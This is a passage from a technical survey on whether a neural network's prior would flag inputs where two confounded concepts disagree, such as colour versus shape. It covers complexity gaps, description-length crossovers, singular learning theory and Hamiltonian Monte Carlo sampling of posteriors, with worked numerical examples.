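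In a third test, the researchers joined pairs of solutions with a path along which the loss on the ambiguous images stayed near zero. On the path from colour to orientation, the networks kept using colour until near the end. The switch between cues usually happened once and quickly, so most networks along the paths relied heavily on one cue or the other. This somewhat supports treating the concepts as separate classes, though a path is only a one-dimensional slice of the space.

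The last piece of evidence is that the smallest network able to learn shape had 16,400 more parameters than the smallest able to learn colour. Converting this difference into a complexity gap requires knowing how many bits of complexity the prior assigns to each parameter. At one bit each, the gap is 16,400 bits. At a thousandth of a bit, it is about 16. Shape would pass a 5% threshold only if each parameter added less than about 0.00026 bits.

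Such an exchange rate may not exist, because the counts compare networks of different sizes. The prior is defined for one network of a fixed size, in which the colour function and the shape function have the same number of parameters available. The probability of each function depends on how precisely those parameters must be set to produce it. The counts also depend on how well training worked, because a small network might be able to represent orientation even if training failed to find the right parameters.

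Together, these results make it likely that the prior favors colour over shape in these networks. But they barely constrain the size of the gap, which determines whether exact Bayesian inference would flag the ambiguous concept.

### What counts as simple depends on the network

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Neural Redshift* that a network's preference for simplicity depends on how the network is built, although the first count had suggested that it was a general feature of neural networks. They gave untrained networks with random weights a grid of two-dimensional points and treated each network's outputs as a greyscale picture. They measured how much fine, high-frequency detail the picture contained, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. These three measures of complexity were closely correlated.

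Networks with ReLU units produced simple pictures at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, the pictures became much more complex as depth or weight size increased, which fits the chaotic regime that Mingard and colleagues used. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed every type of network toward simple functions. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, removed the effect of large weights. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, pushed networks toward complex functions. The width of the network did not affect complexity.

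Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies by making its parameters the coefficients of a sum of waves. With random parameters, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but it was useless in practice. The experiment separates a network's ability to represent simple functions from its preference for them, because this network could represent them but they occupied too little of its parameter space.

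One of their experiments resembles the red square. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of uniform colour, and the label was a number between 0 and 1 that rose in proportion to both the digit and the intensity of the colour. A network could fit the training data using either the digit or the colour, and using the colour was simpler. The researchers multiplied the input of every activation function by a constant, which has the same effect as rescaling the weights. With a small constant, the untrained networks computed simple functions, and after training they relied on colour. With tanh, Gaussian and sine units, a larger constant made the untrained functions more complex, and accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate value.

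These are test results from trained networks, so they don't give posterior odds. But they show that the images alone cannot determine the gap between two concepts, because changing one number in the network's design changed how much it relied on each cue, while the images and labels stayed the same.

Work from 2026 makes the word "simple" harder to pin down. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, use sensitivity, a common measure for functions of binary inputs. One flips each input bit in turn and adds up the probabilities that the output changes:

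I[f] = Σᵢ Pr(f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped))

A function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1. The parity of 20 bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd, has the highest possible sensitivity, 20, because flipping any bit changes the answer. But a program for parity takes only a line or two, so parity is simple under a Solomonoff-style prior, which favors short programs. It is complex for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, because transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity. Which of two confounded concepts is simpler could therefore depend on the prior.

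Peters and colleagues trained transformers on inputs in which noise had flipped some of the bits. The most accurate function on such inputs is often simpler than the one that produced the labels. For randomly chosen functions of a few bits, the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but typically failed to learn the true function. The researchers also constructed cases in which a wrong function was about as accurate as the right one on noisy data, and the transformers learned the wrong one. This result was similar to that of the colour experiment, although the concepts were only approximately confounded. A recurrent network with a weaker preference for simple functions did no better at learning the true function, so weakening the preference is not a remedy by itself.

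Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven definitions of a simple feature from recent research. They include the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the frequency of the function, the number of parameters needed to learn it, and how easily a linear model can read the feature from an untrained network. Researchers have not agreed on which to use, though Paren expects most of the definitions to agree on functions that weren't specially constructed. Paren instead controls difficulty directly by making networks learn the parity of an unknown half of a string of bits, which is harder for longer strings.

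Transformers coped better with wrong labels in these tests, while fully connected networks coped better with long strings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, and the learning rates and regularization differed. The results on training time are more useful for measuring a prior. With 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity and 10,000 training steps, the transformer got 50.6% of its training examples right, about the same as guessing. With ten times as many steps, it got every test example right. The network only needed longer to train, so its failure in the short run didn't show that its prior gave parity too little weight. An exact Bayesian learner has no training time, so which concept a network learns first, or learns within a fixed number of steps, isn't direct evidence about prior odds.

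*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a theoretical argument that choosing the smallest weights that perform a task already very strongly favors algorithmically simple functions, meaning those that short programs can compute. The argument applies most directly to the single solution that weight decay searches for, but a function's prior probability depends on all the parameter settings that compute it, including those with larger weights.

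Better design cannot produce a network free of such preferences either. *Solomonoff induction* presents an argument, originally from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence in which every bit is one to which the program gave a probability of at most 50%. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it. Any learner that people can run must therefore do badly on some patterns with a short description.

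### Estimating volumes that are too small to count

Random sampling will practically never produce a particular large network, so newer methods start from a trained one. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the chance that random initialization lands in the region around a trained network where behavior is almost the same. From the trained parameters, they move in a random direction until the outputs differ by more than a small fixed amount, record the distance, and repeat in other directions. They estimate the region's volume from these distances, each raised to the power of the number of parameters, and correct for the bell-shaped distribution of the initial weights.

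Because of this power, a few rare directions in which the network can move a long way account for nearly all of the volume, and a random sample usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose report that the plain estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by sampling more often in directions where training statistics suggest the loss surface is flat.

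For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits for each of its 31 million parameters. The estimate depends on how closely the behavior must match. It also covers only one region of parameter space, and many distant parameter settings may compute the same function.

Their most relevant test compared two image classifiers. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for errors on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one generalized worse. The two networks are similar to a pair of confounded concepts, since they agree on one set of images and differ on others. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller local volume, as one would expect if its function was more complex, but it had the larger volume for much of training.

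Ranking two networks is much easier than measuring their odds to within a few bits. If an estimate of 1.2 billion bits is off by one part in a million, the error is 1,200 bits, while flagging at a 5% threshold depends on whether the gap between the networks is above or below 4.2 bits. Errors that affected both networks equally would partly cancel, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

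They compare their measure with the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks as the tolerated loss falls. If V(c) is the volume in which the loss is within c of the minimum, then for small c

V(c) ∝ c^λ

and λ is the coefficient. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, which indicates a simpler solution. But λ leaves out the constant of proportionality, so two concepts with the same coefficient can still have very different volumes.

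For confounded concepts, only the ratio of the two volumes matters. The most direct way to estimate it is to guess parameters at random and keep every network that fits the training data. These networks are exact samples from the posterior, so one can count how many label the red square 0. But if one random network in a billion fits the data, each sample takes a billion guesses on average. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that earlier experiments of this kind used at most 32 training images and two classes, because the computation needed grows so quickly with more images or classes.

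Pakman and colleagues measured relative volumes with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that doesn't rely on random guessing to find rare settings of the weights. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The algorithm moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It favors moves toward combinations with low estimated counts. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, its estimates give the relative number of settings for each one, even when these numbers differ by many orders of magnitude. The longest run took about 600 hours.

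Among settings of the basic network that fit 30 handwritten digits perfectly, the most common test accuracy was 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for networks trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap shrank with more data in most comparisons but didn't disappear. At these sizes, then, a trained network is not typical of the networks that fit the data. Some of the preference for colour in the experiments by Scimeca and colleagues could therefore come from gradient descent rather than the prior.

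The same algorithm could measure the gap between colour and shape directly if test accuracy were replaced with the share of conflict inputs that a network labels by shape. The odds of colour over shape would then be the number of settings that fit the training data and label every conflict input by colour, divided by the number that fit the data and label every one by shape. Pakman and colleagues made estimates only within a window of test accuracy 10 percentage points wide around the most common value, but this measurement would have to cover the whole range from all colour to all shape.

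## Checking how the odds change as training data grows

Suppose someone has measured the gap between colour and shape with 1,000 training images and now plans to use 100,000. Whether the old figure still applies depends on whether any of the new images separate the concepts, and on whether the learner's hypotheses are functions with definite labels or networks whose output probabilities vary smoothly with their parameters.

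### When every new example fits both concepts

With definite labels, adding more red circles and blue squares doesn't change the odds between the colour function and the shape function, but it eliminates functions that follow neither concept. Suppose that after 1,000 images colour has 80% of the posterior probability, shape has 10%, and assorted other functions share the last 10%, with half of them, by weight, giving a 0 to any given unseen image. Label 0 then has a probability of 15% for the red square and 5% for a red circle that was not in the training set. If the next 99,000 images eliminate all the other functions, these figures become 11% and 0%, and the remaining doubt about the red square comes entirely from the ambiguity between colour and shape.

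A red square in the training set has a much larger effect. If a random 2% of labels are wrong, a red square labelled 0 is 49 times as probable under shape as under colour, which reduces the gap by 5.6 bits. Four such images overturn a 20-bit gap.

### When a few examples separate the concepts

In real data, two cues seldom agree in every example. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out how much data a learner needs before rare disagreements outweigh its preference for the simpler cue. They treat learning as compression. A sender and a receiver both have the images, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model p, which takes L(p) bits, and then uses the model to encode the labels. A label to which the model gave probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so a confident correct prediction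 costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. The total length of this two-part code is

total bits = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x), summed over the N training examples

The same sum also describes a Bayesian learner whose prior gives each model a probability of 2^−L(p), because the difference between two models' totals is then the base-2 logarithm of their posterior odds.

Part of the cost per label comes from randomness in the labels themselves and is the same for every model. The rest is an excess that depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The simpler model starts with a lower total but pays a larger excess on each example, so the more accurate model overtakes it at

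N = complexity gap / difference in excess bits per example

Suppose that shape always predicts the label, that colour predicts it 99% of the time, and that the shape model takes 200 more bits to describe. The colour model does best by giving its answer a probability of 99%. It then loses 0.0145 bits on each ordinary image and 6.6 bits on each exception, an average of 0.081 bits per image. The shape model loses nothing, so the two models become equally probable after 200/0.081, or about 2,500, examples.

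| How often colour is right | Excess bits per example | Crossover with a 200-bit gap | Exceptions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 | about 250 examples | 62 |
| 90% | 0.469 | about 430 | 43 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 2,500 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 17,500 | 18 |
| 99.99% | 0.0015 | about 136,000 | 14 |
| 100% | 0 | never | none |

Fewer exceptions are needed when they make up a smaller share of the images, because a more confident colour model loses more likelihood on each mistake. Memorizing the exceptions wouldn't help the colour model either, because specifying which 25 of 2,500 images are exceptions takes about 200 bits, the same as the gap.

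A Bayesian learner would be in doubt only briefly. With a 5% threshold, it flags the red square while the gap is within 4.2 bits of zero. At 0.081 bits per example, the gap crosses that range in about 105 examples, which contain one exception on average. After 2,000 examples the gap is still about 38 bits, so the learner is almost certain of colour, and by 3,000 it is almost certain of shape. Because the exceptions arrive irregularly, the crossover can come several hundred examples earlier or later, but the period of doubt is still short.

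### The coloured-digit experiments

Marty and colleagues tested this theory on the task of deciding whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Each digit was red or green, and the images came from two sources, or "environments". In one, red went with label 1 and green with label 0, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In Scenario A, a quarter of the images came from the second environment, so colour predicted the label correctly for 75% of images and the digit for all of them. In Scenario B, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and label noise limited the digit to 85% accuracy. Each image in Scenario B also had a watermark down its right-hand edge, a 32-pixel pattern chosen from 50 used only for that environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then read the label from the colour without error.

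The researchers needed each feature's description length, in bits, to predict the crossovers. They trained networks on larger and larger sets of data in which only that feature predicted the label. They then added up how much worse each network did on new examples than the one trained on the largest set, so a feature that a network learns from few examples has a short description length. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on the mixed data. They shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy to find which feature these networks relied on.

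The networks in Scenario A relied on colour when data was scarce and then switched to the digit. In Scenario B they relied on the digit first and switched to the watermark later. As the theory predicts, the switch in Scenario A came earlier when the colour was less reliable, and the switch in Scenario B came later when there were more watermark patterns. Across all settings, the predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it compares models that each use a separate feature, but the networks switched gradually and used both features near the crossover.

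This is good evidence for the form of the trade-off, but it doesn't measure the gap in an exact Bayesian prior. The researchers obtained the complexity penalties by training the same kind of network with the same optimizer, so the penalties already include any preference that comes from gradient descent. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining on varied data lowers the penalty for complex models. If so, a network that had already seen many shapes might have a much smaller gap than a new one.

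More data doesn't always favor the intended concept. In Scenario B, the networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to something more accurate. If people had the digit in mind, that switch was away from the intended concept. Neither scenario had perfect confounding, for which the theory predicts no crossover.

### When the parameters are continuous

So far, the complexity gap has been a fixed number that separating examples could offset. In a network with continuous parameters and probabilistic outputs, the gap can grow with the amount of training data, even if no example separates the concepts. This result comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

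Take a region U of parameter space around a solution w*. Let φ(w) be the prior density and L_n(w) the average loss on n examples, where the loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to its label. The posterior probability of the region is proportional to

Z_n(U) = ∫_U exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The free energy of the region is F_n(U) = −log Z_n(U), so a lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. For large n, Watanabe's formula gives

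F_n(U) ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n

where λ is the local learning coefficient, the exponent that describes how fast the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use this formula to compare two solutions, A and B. If their losses are equal, the first terms cancel and

odds of A over B ≈ C × n^(λ_B − λ_A)

Here C stands for everything that does not depend on n, including the prior density around each solution. (The formula leaves out corrections that grow even more slowly than log n.)

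A rough argument explains the power of n. If a parameter setting has an average loss c above the minimum, n examples multiply its weight by e^(−nc), so only settings within about 1/n of the minimum loss keep much of their weight. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, so as n grows, it shrinks more slowly for the solution with the lower λ.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example with one parameter w and a loss of w². The values of w whose loss is within c of the minimum form an interval of length 2√c, so λ is 1/2. If the loss were w⁴, the interval would have length 2c^(1/4) and λ would be 1/4. With a hundred times as much data, the first interval becomes ten times shorter and the second only about three times shorter.

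In a conventional statistical model, each parameter that the data determine adds 1/2 to λ, so a difference of 2 is like four extra parameters to determine. With that difference, a hundredfold increase in data multiplies the odds by 100², or 10,000, and each doubling of the data adds 2 bits to the gap. Suppose the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of colour at 1,000 examples, and that every example fits both concepts:

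| Training examples | Probability of shape, fixed odds | Probability of shape, λ higher by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 3% |
| 4,000 | 11% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 11% | 0.001% |

With a 5% threshold, the learner in the last column would flag the red square at 1,000 examples and stop doing so before 1,600.

### Why the odds can move without separating examples

Additional red circles and blue squares lower the probability of inaccurate versions of both the colour and shape solutions, but give no evidence for one over the other. A network close to the colour solution might give red circles label 1 with 97% probability, while the solution itself gives 99.9%. Each red circle slightly reduces that network's probability, and thousands of them reduce it to almost nothing. The same happens around the shape solution. If sorting by shape requires more precise parameter settings,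 more of the networks near the shape solution are inaccurate, and that region loses probability faster than the region around the colour solution.

With definite labels, a small change to the parameters usually leaves every label the same, so it doesn't worsen the fit. λ is therefore effectively zero for both concepts, and the odds stay fixed as the training data grows.

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) derive the growth in odds for computer programs. They make the space of programs continuous by letting a machine misread each part of a program's code with some probability. They also give every label a small chance of being wrong, so that no outcome is impossible. Two programs that are right on every input the training distribution can produce then have the same loss on every dataset. But as the data grow, the posterior increasingly favors the neighborhood of the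 program with the lower λ. Error correction, which protects a program's output from misread code, can keep λ low. The argument covers confounded concepts because the programs need to agree only on possible training inputs.

Murfet and Troiani warn that the smaller terms in the free energy may matter a good deal for programs. The constant C could easily be more important than λ. If one concept is 50 bits behind another because of C, but has a λ that is lower by 2, it catches up only at 2^25 examples, or about 34 million. So the concept with the lower λ isn't necessarily the one a learner favors on a realistic training set.

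*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects λ to description length by proving an upper bound on the code length that Solomonoff's distribution gives to n random samples. Besides the loss, the bound contains a constant for the program that describes the model, a λ log n term and a small correction. An upper bound doesn't give the odds between two concepts, but this one suggests how to extend the earlier calculation. If, apart from the loss, the shape model needs 200 + 2 log₂ n more bits than a colour model that is right 99% of the time, the crossover moves from about 2,500 examples to about 2,760. The logarithmic term makes little difference here because exceptions to the colour model accumulate in proportion to n. With perfect confounding, there are no exceptions to offset this term.

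### Trained networks with a choice of solutions

Wang and Murfet tested whether λ affects which of two equally accurate solutions a network learns. They used a task from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in which small transformers judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training set left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was badly nested, such as "))((". Checking the nesting and checking that the numbers were equal therefore both fit the training data perfectly. The omitted strings were the conflict inputs, because a network that had learned nesting would reject them all and one that had learned counting would accept them all.

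Wang and Murfet estimated λ by running a noisy form of gradient descent near a trained network and measuring how far the loss rose on average. They also estimated how each kind of training string affected λ for each rule. They used these results to build two modified training sets in which the two rules still agreed on the label of every string. They then trained 100 networks on each set and tested them on the conflict inputs, counting rejection as correct.

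| Training data | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on conflict inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| With added strings that were nested except for two extra closing brackets | higher for nesting, almost unchanged for counting | 0.004 |
| With added strings whose counts were nearly equal | lower for both, but much lower for nesting | 0.497 |

Wang and Murfet chose the strings in the third row to raise λ for counting, but the strings lowered it for nesting instead. The behavior still changed in the direction expected from the relative coefficients. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may have failed with larger ones.

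If the 100 networks were samples from a posterior, a learner that averaged their predictions would assign about a 31% probability to rejecting the conflict inputs on the original data, and so would flag the ambiguity. Once the training set included the strings with extra closing brackets, the learner would no longer flag it. So it matters which confounded examples a training set contains, as well as how many. But the experiment changed the mix of examples, so it didn't test whether the odds grow as a power of n.

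### Solutions with unequal losses

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider a simple solution that departs from what its designers intended and a more complex one that matches it. The complex solution has a slightly lower loss. If the smaller terms in the free energy cancel, the posterior favors the simple solution as long as

n / log n < difference in λ / difference in loss

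For the colour shortcut that is right 99% of the time, the difference in loss from the intended concept is 0.056 in natural-logarithm units. With a difference of 2 in λ, exact Bayesian inference would favor the shortcut up to about 190 examples and the intended concept after that. With a difference of 100, the switch would come at about 17,000 examples.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best possible, and n counts episodes of experience. The proof requires that no episode's reward can exceed the best expected reward from its starting position, which holds if actions have predictable results.

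Their experiment used a mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the runs with reported average coefficients, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse's behavior stayed nearly constant for long periods and then changed quickly. It first moved up or left at random, with a mean estimated λ of 28 over 25 training runs. It then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there, and λ averaged 126. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was, and λ averaged 329. At each change, regret fell and λ rose, as the theory predicts.

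If the cheese is always in the corner during training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" are perfectly confounded. Both have zero regret, so the critical amount of data is infinite. Elliott and colleagues cite Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), who found that agents trained this way went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

In the final stage of every run, λ also fell gradually while the mouse's behavior hardly changed. So λ depends on both the concept and how a network implements it. For a Bayesian learner, the implementations with the lowest λ come to account for most of a concept's posterior probability as data accumulate, but an estimate from a single trained network could miss them.

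### How far this applies to gradient descent

The free energy formula describes a posterior, which gradient descent may not follow. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to experiments by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and later settled on a memorizing solution with a higher one. A posterior would favor these solutions in the same order as n increased. This similarity, like the mouse's progress, concerns the order in which solutions appear. It doesn't show that the proportion of training runs that find each solution matches the posterior odds, as a prediction about flagging would require.

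Levine lists a simple version of the problem as unsolved in September 2026. An agent learns by imitation in a one-dimensional game where the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so "move right" and "go to the coin" fit the training data equally well. For linear policies, how the game state is encoded as numbers determines which rule the agent follows when the coin is elsewhere, and the random starting weights make no difference. For networks of finite width trained by gradient descent, nobody had worked out the probability that the agent follows "move right", even for a network with two hidden units.

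## Sampling a network's posterior where the concepts disagree

Researchers can remove the influence of gradient descent training by sampling parameter settings from the posterior and averaging their predictions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does this sampling by treating a parameter setting as a particle on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its path in many small steps and usually keeps the end point as the next sample, rejecting some to correct for simulation errors. If it runs long enough, the share of samples in each region matches that region's posterior probability. Averaging the samples' probabilities for label 0 at the red square would then show whether the learner flags the ambiguity.

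Running HMC for long enough takes a great deal of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied it to a 20-layer residual network and 40,960 photographs, using 512 specialized processors. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step used all the photographs. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

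For some test photographs, some sampled networks gave the true label a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. So a posterior can contain confident networks that contradict each other, as Wilson's account requires, and averaging their answers gives a moderate probability. On ordinary test photographs, the average was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. On corrupted photographs it was less accurate than the ensemble, and when the corruption was severe even a single trained network did better.

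Three independent runs, or chains, gave some indication of how well HMC had covered the posterior. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on ordinary test photographs varied nearly as much within one chain as across all three together, although some individual weights differed greatly between chains. Chains would probably disagree most on conflict inputs, so predictions for those inputs may be more like the remaining 9%.

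### Weights that the training data don't constrain

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explained why HMC did so badly on corrupted images. Their simplest case is the MNIST handwritten digits, where the pixels in the corners are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A first-layer weight w attached to such a pixel always gets multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, then

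p(w | D) = p(w)

The posterior for this weight is the same as the prior, however many digits the network trains on. Each HMC sample therefore gives the weight a random value from the prior. The MAP solution gives it the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior. If noise lights up the pixel in a test image, the MAP solution multiplies the pixel's value by zero, while each HMC sample multiplies it by a different random number.

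The same happens with any linear dependence among the inputs, such as two pixels that are always equally bright. Suppose every training input x satisfies c · x = c₀ for some fixed c and c₀. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance on the first layer's weights and biases, the posterior for the matching combination of weights and bias equals its prior, as in Poirier's result about nonidentified parameters. The MAP solution sets that combination to zero. In convolutional networks, the relevant dependence is within the small patches that the first layer processes.

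The effect on accuracy can be large. On heavily pixelated test photographs, the residual network's model average got 44% right and its MAP solution got 69%, although the average was more than 5 percentage points better on clean photographs. Small training sets constrain fewer directions. Training on 50 digits of 784 pixels each leaves more than 700 directions unconstrained, and HMC then scored 53.4% and the MAP solution 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, HMC scored 90.3% and the MAP solution 90.2%.

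A red square can have the same effect. Suppose all the circles and squares are centred, equally wide and on a black background. The corners of a square lie outside the circle, so in training only blue squares cover those pixels, and their red channel is always zero. A red square makes it nonzero. The sampled networks have random weights on these inputs, so their outputs vary, and the learner may well flag the image.

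But this doubt comes from unfamiliar pixels. A red circle with a stray red dot in one corner would cause some of it too, even though both concepts label that image 1. If the shapes appeared in different positions, red circles would sometimes cover the same pixels, and this source of doubt would disappear. Colour and shape would remain as confounded as before.

### Ten pixels that give away the label

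Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also modified MNIST so that ten pixels correlated perfectly with the label. A network could then fit the training data using either the digit or those ten pixels. In the test images, none of the ten pixels was lit.

| Method | Accuracy, convolutional network | Log-likelihood, convolutional network | Accuracy, fully connected network | Log-likelihood, fully connected network |
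|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 48.6% | −2.21 | 88.7% | −0.53 |
| HMC | 64.3% | −1.33 | 90.8% | −0.60 |
| Ensemble of ten MAP solutions | 73.0% | −1.04 | 88.7% | −0.53 |

The log-likelihood is the average natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct digit, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits would score −2.30. The convolutional MAP solution scored barely better, even though it got nearly half the digits right, because it was so confident when wrong. HMC's score corresponds to a typical probability of 27% for the correct digit, compared with 11% for the MAP solution and 35% for the ensemble.

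For the convolutional network, averaging over the posterior kept information about the digits that the single solution had lost or overridden. This is some evidence against the view that a posterior is always as one-sided as a trained network. But it doesn't show that the learner would flag a conflict input, such as a handwritten 3 with the pixels for 7 lit, because the experiment included none. With no pixels lit, the pixel rule gives no answer, and a network that relies mainly on the pixels may use the digit instead.

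Part of HMC's lower confidence could also come from unconstrained weights. The dataset is adapted from one in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), where the position of a single lit pixel gives the label. If exactly one of the ten pixels is lit in every training image, their values always add up to 1, and this linear dependence would leave some combination of the weights unconstrained. In the test images the values add up to 0, so the HMC samples would respond partly at random. The HMC result also comes from one chain of 100 steps, with the first ten discarded.

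Jacobsen and colleagues made a second dataset that would be a better test. They gave each digit class its own background texture in the training images, then paired digits with textures at random in the test images, so about nine in ten test images had the texture of the wrong class. A residual network with standard training made no errors on the training images but got 87.8% of the test images wrong, close to the 90% expected from a network that used only texture. Sampling a posterior on this dataset would show directly how much probability went to the digit's class when the texture matched a different class.

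Disagreement among networks can be misleading when a cue is missing. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three small networks to sort digits into three groups, using digits whose colour always matched their group. They showed the networks uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from training. On virtually every image, each network was fully confident and the three gave conflicting answers. When a single coloured pixel replaced the full colouring, the networks came to agree more as training went on.

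Three networks that all rely on colour can still respond differently to an image without any, so the first ensemble's disagreement doesn't show that its networks had learned different concepts. On uncoloured digits from the training groups, accuracy was only 41%, where chance is about 33%, so the ensemble had learned little about the digits. Wimmer and colleagues also point out that networks can all settle on the same shortcut, in which case they show no disagreement.

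### A posterior small enough to calculate

A model with two weights shows how much difference averaging makes at a real conflict input. The model gives label 1 probability σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number z, called a logit, into a probability. Both weights have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The training inputs are (1, 3), labelled 1, and (−1, −3), labelled 0. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly, but the second is three times as large.

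The data depend only on the combined logit w₁ + 3w₂. Suppose the learner has found it to be 5, and treat that value as exact. The weights must then have the form

(w₁, w₂) = 0.5 × (1, 3) + z × (3, −1)/√10

where z can be any number, because moving in the direction (3, −1) doesn't change the combined logit. The posterior for z is its prior, a standard normal distribution, and the MAP solution sets z to 0.

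At the conflict input (1, −3), the first feature indicates label 1 and the second indicates label 0. The logit there is

w₁ − 3w₂ = −4 + 6z/√10

which has a mean of −4 and a variance of 36/10, or 3.6. The MAP solution uses −4 and gives the larger feature's answer a probability of σ(4), about 98%. Averaging σ over the whole distribution gives about 94%. The smaller feature's answer therefore gets 1.8% from the MAP solution and 6.2% from the model average, so only the average flags the input at a 5% threshold. At a 1% threshold, both do.

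| Size of second feature relative to first | Mean logit at the conflict input | Variance | Smaller feature's answer, MAP | Smaller feature's answer, model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 0 | 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | −3.0 | 3.2 | 4.7% | 12% |
| 3 | −4.0 | 3.6 | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| 10 | −4.9 | 4.0 | 0.7% | 3.4% |

(In the first row, neither feature is smaller, and each one's answer gets 50%.)

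Averaging helps, but it doesn't undo the preference for the larger feature. Only about 1.8% of the posterior's weight lies on settings that favor the smaller feature's answer. The rest of the 6.2% comes from settings that favor the larger feature's answer without high confidence.

The doubt also fades as the training set grows. With these inputs, the MAP solution's combined logit reaches 5 after about 75 examples and 10 after about 22,000. At 10, the variance at the conflict input is still 3.6, because the data never constrain z and the posterior stays as spread out as before in the direction that separates the features. But the mean has moved to −8, so the model average gives the smaller feature's answer a probability of only 0.2%, which no longer signals that the concept is ambiguous.

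The example also shows that a Gaussian prior on weights differs from a description-length prior. "Use the first feature" and "use the second feature" are about equally long instructions, so a description-length prior would give them a complexity gap near zero and a probability of about 50% each, whatever the sizes of the features. The Gaussian prior penalizes squared weights. Reaching a logit of 5 takes a weight of 5 on the first feature alone, but only 5/3 on the second alone. The prior density of the second solution is therefore higher by a factor of e^11.1, or about 16 bits.

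The model average of 94% to 6% corresponds to an effective gap of about 4 bits, rather than those 16, because most of the posterior lies on settings that use both features. Comparing the prior density of one pure colour solution with that of one pure shape solution could therefore badly overstate the exact learner's confidence.

Changing the second feature's units so that its numbers are a third as large would bring both answers to 50%. For images, brightness and contrast can therefore affect which concept a network's prior favors, as can the way the image is encoded.

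Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior, EmpCov, that reduces the random responses to corrupted images. It gives first-layer weights very little variance in directions in which the training inputs hardly vary, and it made HMC more accurate on many kinds of corruption. In the two-feature model, the same idea would hold z near 0 and return the average to the MAP solution's 98%. A prior that makes a network robust to meaningless noise can thus remove the variation that would have produced a warning. EmpCov brought no real improvement on the images with ten telltale pixels, because those pixels vary a lot across the training images.

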